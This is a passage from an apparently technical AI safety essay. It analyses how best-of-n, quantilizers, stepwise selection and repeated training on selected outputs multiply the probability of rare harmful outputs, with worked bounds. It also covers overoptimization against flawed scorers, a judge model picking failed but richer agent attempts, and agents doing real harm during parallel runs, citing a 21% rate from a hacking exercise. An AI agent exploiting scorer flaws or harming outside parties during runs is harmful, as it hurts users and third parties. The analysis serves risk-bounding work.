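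| 25% | 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 2.2% |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 4 in 10 billion | 1 in 43,000 |

The 50% row is the most worrying because a reviewer checking the steps one at a time would find nothing unusual in any of them.

A much better bound holds if every step carries only a small risk. If the base does harm with probability at most p at each step, whatever came before, then selection raises that probability to at most np, and the total probability of harm over T steps is at most Tnp. But the limit of p has to hold even in situations that the base alone would almost never reach.

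Selecting block by block can have about the same KL divergence as selecting once among complete responses, but a much higher ceiling on the density ratio. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of blockwise best-of-n is at most the expected number of blocks times the usual formula. For ten blocks with four candidates each, this bound is 6.4 nats, about the same as the divergence of best-of-1,575 on complete responses. Divergence adds up across blocks while the ceiling multiplies, so the ceiling is about a million for the blockwise method, compared with 1,575 for the single selection.

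Developers have a good reason to accept the higher ceiling, because stepwise selection gets high scores with little computation. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two methods on 1,024 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. With four candidates for each block of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), blockwise methods got a higher worst-case reward than best-of-16 on whole responses of 256 tokens. A full response has 16 blocks, so the ceiling for blockwise selection is 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, compared with 16 for best-of-16.

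Stepwise selection isn't always the stronger method. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, argue that it commits an agent to its current plan and can make it miss an easier route. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, their system chose among ten complete attempts by an agent using GPT-5 and succeeded 69.9% of the time. An earlier system, also using GPT-5, selected at every step and succeeded 63.4% of the time. The two systems used different agents, so the method of selection may not explain the whole gap.

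Quantilizing at every step has the same problem, with a ceiling of (1/q)ᵀ. This is why Taylor warned, as MIRI reports, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. But at a given average rank, a quantilizer has a lower ceiling than best-of-n, and the gap compounds with each step. A 0.4-quantilizer has the same average rank as best-of-4, but its ceiling is 2.5 per step instead of 4. Over ten steps, its ceiling is about 9,500, which is 110 times lower than best-of-4's. If the total score is the sum of the ranks at each step, the two do equally well on average.

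A quantilizer's ceiling per step also doesn't have to be a whole number. A developer who wants an overall ceiling of 100 for ten steps can allow a factor of only about 1.58 at each step. Even best-of-2 at every step has an overall ceiling of 1,024. Picking at random from the best seven of eleven candidates gives the same average rank as best-of-2, but its ceiling is 11/7 per step, or about 92 overall. This requires eleven candidates per step instead of two.

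A sampler can also generate a response step by step without multiplying the ceiling. Suppose the target is a 0.01-quantilizer over complete responses. At any point in the text, the base model has some chance of finishing with a response in the top 1%. The sampler multiplies the base probability of each possible next step by that chance after the step and divides by the chance before it. Over the whole response the intermediate chances cancel, so every response in the top 1% is exactly 100 times as likely as under the base model.

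In practice a trained scorer has to estimate those chances, and its errors can grow as the text gets longer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proposes a mathematical model of such scorers and shows that, in this model, occasionally erasing some of the text and continuing from an earlier point can keep the errors from growing.

### Training on the winners and selecting again

When developers fine-tune a model on the answers that best-of-n selects, the trained model becomes the base for any later selection. Suppose it copies the best-of-n distribution perfectly and the scorer stays the same. A single answer from the new model then has a rank of at most u, measured against the original base, with probability uⁿ. If someone draws n answers from the new model, all of them rank no higher than u with probability

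(uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²).

This is the formula for best-of-n² on the original base. Each further round raises the expression to the power n, so k rounds are equivalent to best-of-nᵏ.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) use this fact deliberately in *BOND*, which trains a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution. Doing this directly for a large n takes many samples per prompt and makes the training more sensitive to errors in the estimated ranks. Sessa and colleagues therefore set n to 2 and periodically replace the model they select from with the newly trained one. If each round copied the best-of-2 distribution perfectly, ten rounds would amount to best-of-1,024 and twenty to best-of-1,048,576.

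They warn that too large an n eventually causes overoptimization. With repeated rounds, the danger is training for too long. In the earlier example, where the score is accurate except in the top 1% and every output there is worthless, the average true value is 0.49 under the base and 0.81 after three perfect rounds of best-of-2. It falls to 0.27 after seven rounds and is practically zero after ten. Reaching that point doesn't require 1,024 draws per prompt, so the amount of computation, which discourages a large n in ordinary use, does much less to prevent overoptimization here.

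If the developer retrains the scorer between rounds, the ceiling of nᵏ still holds, because each round multiplies any output's probability by at most n, whatever the scorer. But k rounds are no longer equivalent to best-of-nᵏ. A harmful output now has to rank near the top under every scorer to get the full increase, so using scorers with different flaws offers some protection.

Imperfect copying is worse, because it can introduce harm that the base never had. Suppose the base does harm with probability p, and each round of training adds at most ε to the probability of harm. One round turns p into at most np + ε, the next turns that into at most n²p + nε + ε, and after k rounds the probability is at most

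nᵏ × p + ε × (nᵏ − 1)/(n − 1).

For ten rounds of best-of-2, this is 1,024p + 1,023ε. A copying error of one in a million per round therefore adds almost as much to the total as a harm that the original base produced once in a million answers.

Published accounts rarely give enough detail to calculate k for a commercial model. Lambert describes training on selected answers as widely used but poorly documented. Developers can do it after teaching a model to follow instructions or after reinforcement learning, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They usually generate the candidates with the model they are training, which may already be the product of earlier selection.

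Some selection methods keep the best answer to each prompt, while others pool the answers to all the prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers to each, the five best answers overall include two for one prompt and none for another. The average cost of the kept answers still can't exceed four times the base's average over the five prompts, by the same argument as for the finite-sample quantilizer. But pooling can change how much influence each prompt's answers have on training.

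Keeping several winners can turn the training data into a quantilizer's output. *TSR* (2026), a method for training agents that act over several turns, samples N complete attempts from the current model and keeps the L with the highest total reward. A model that reproduced each kept attempt with equal probability would be a finite-sample quantilizer with a ceiling of N/L. *TSR* instead uses the kept attempts for reinforcement learning, so the ceiling applies to the training data but not to the resulting model. Other versions search for high-scoring actions at every turn, which adds the stepwise multiplication.

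Repeated quantilizing multiplies in the same way, since the top tenth of the top tenth is the top hundredth. Applying a q-quantilizer for k perfect rounds is equivalent to applying a qᵏ-quantilizer once. The quantilizer's advantage over best-of-n doesn't compound over rounds as it does over steps. To match the average rank of best-of-1,024, the quantilizer needs a combined ceiling of about 512 over all rounds. This is the same twofold difference as for a single choice.

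Engineers use repeated quantilizing as an ordinary optimizer, called the cross-entropy method. It samples possible solutions, keeps a top percentage, refits the sampling distribution to those and repeats. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows that when scores are noisy, this favours solutions with a high upper quantile over those with a high average. Suppose half of the solutions always score 20, and the other half score 100 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The top 5% of scores all come from the second group, even though its average score is only 10.

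The factor nᵏ is relative to the original base model. It matters when the evidence of safety is about that model, such as the argument that it imitates decent people. A developer who measures how often the finished model does harm can ignore the earlier rounds, because best-of-n at the time of use multiplies the measured rate by at most n.

### Candidates that act before anyone chooses

An agent that sends emails or buys things can do harm while it works, even if its attempt isn't chosen. Below, e is the expected harm during one run, and c is the expected harm from using its result. If the runs don't affect one another, the expected totals are as follows.

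| Method | Harm during the runs | Harm from the chosen result |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the base | e | c |
| Best-of-n | n × e | at most n × c |
| Random pick from the top N/M of N runs | N × e | at most M × c |

No scorer can reduce the harm done during the runs. At the 21% rate from the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, about two of ten parallel runs would affect real people or organisations, even if a perfect scorer then picked a harmless one.

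A finite-sample quantilizer usually does more harm during sampling than best-of-n with the same ceiling, because it needs many more runs. Chan's rejection sampler avoids this problem. With q = 0.01, it makes 100 runs on average, so it does about as much harm during sampling as best-of-100.

The obvious remedy is to run each candidate in a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment, and apply only the winner's changes to the real one. Behavior Judge, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' system for computer use, makes up to ten complete attempts at a task on separate virtual machines. It turns each attempt into a short account of what the agent did and what changed on the screen, then has a model compare the accounts and pick one attempt. In its best configuration, five attempts came from an agent using GPT-5 and five from one using Claude Opus 4.5. The expected cost of the chosen attempt is then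 at most five times that of the GPT-5 agent plus five times that of the Claude agent.

The judge sometimes chose a failed attempt over a correct one because its account was richer, and selection can amplify this kind of flaw. In these failed attempts, the agent made the right changes with code, failed to detect them, and overwrote them by clicking around the screen. The clicking added detail that was missing from a correct attempt that finished in one step of code. Four of the 12 judging failures that remained after human review had this cause. In a sandbox, the nine rejected attempts disappear, so the flaw affects only the one result the user receives.

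Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that attempts run on separate virtual machines can still interfere with one another through email, cloud storage or a shopping cart. Even n × e may be too low an estimate in such cases, because one attempt can change the conditions for the next. For example, two attempts might each order an item that the user wanted only once, although either order alone would have been correct. They avoided part of this problem in their tests by leaving out eight OSWorld tasks that needed a Google Drive account.

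*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a lighter form of isolation for agents that work on files. Each candidate gets its own view of the same folder, and the system copies a file only when a candidate changes it. Creating a view takes less than a millisecond. The accompanying software includes a best-of-n mode, which applies the highest-scoring candidate's changes to the real folder and discards the rest. Another mode accepts the first candidate that succeeds. The expected cost of the accepted result is still at most n times that of a single candidate, because the bound comes from adding up the costs of all n candidates and holds however one of them is chosen.

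The prototype isolates only files. If a losing candidate has sent a message over the network, discarding its branch doesn't recall the message. Wang and Zheng suggest holding all outside actions in a queue until the system has chosen a winner, but leave this for future work. A queue would work for an email that needs no reply, but not for a negotiation with a supplier, because the candidate can't continue until the supplier answers.

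The more runs a method needs, the better its sandbox has to be. If a sandbox prevents 99% of the harm that occurs during runs, a quantilizer that makes 10,000 runs still does as much of that harm as 100 runs without a sandbox.
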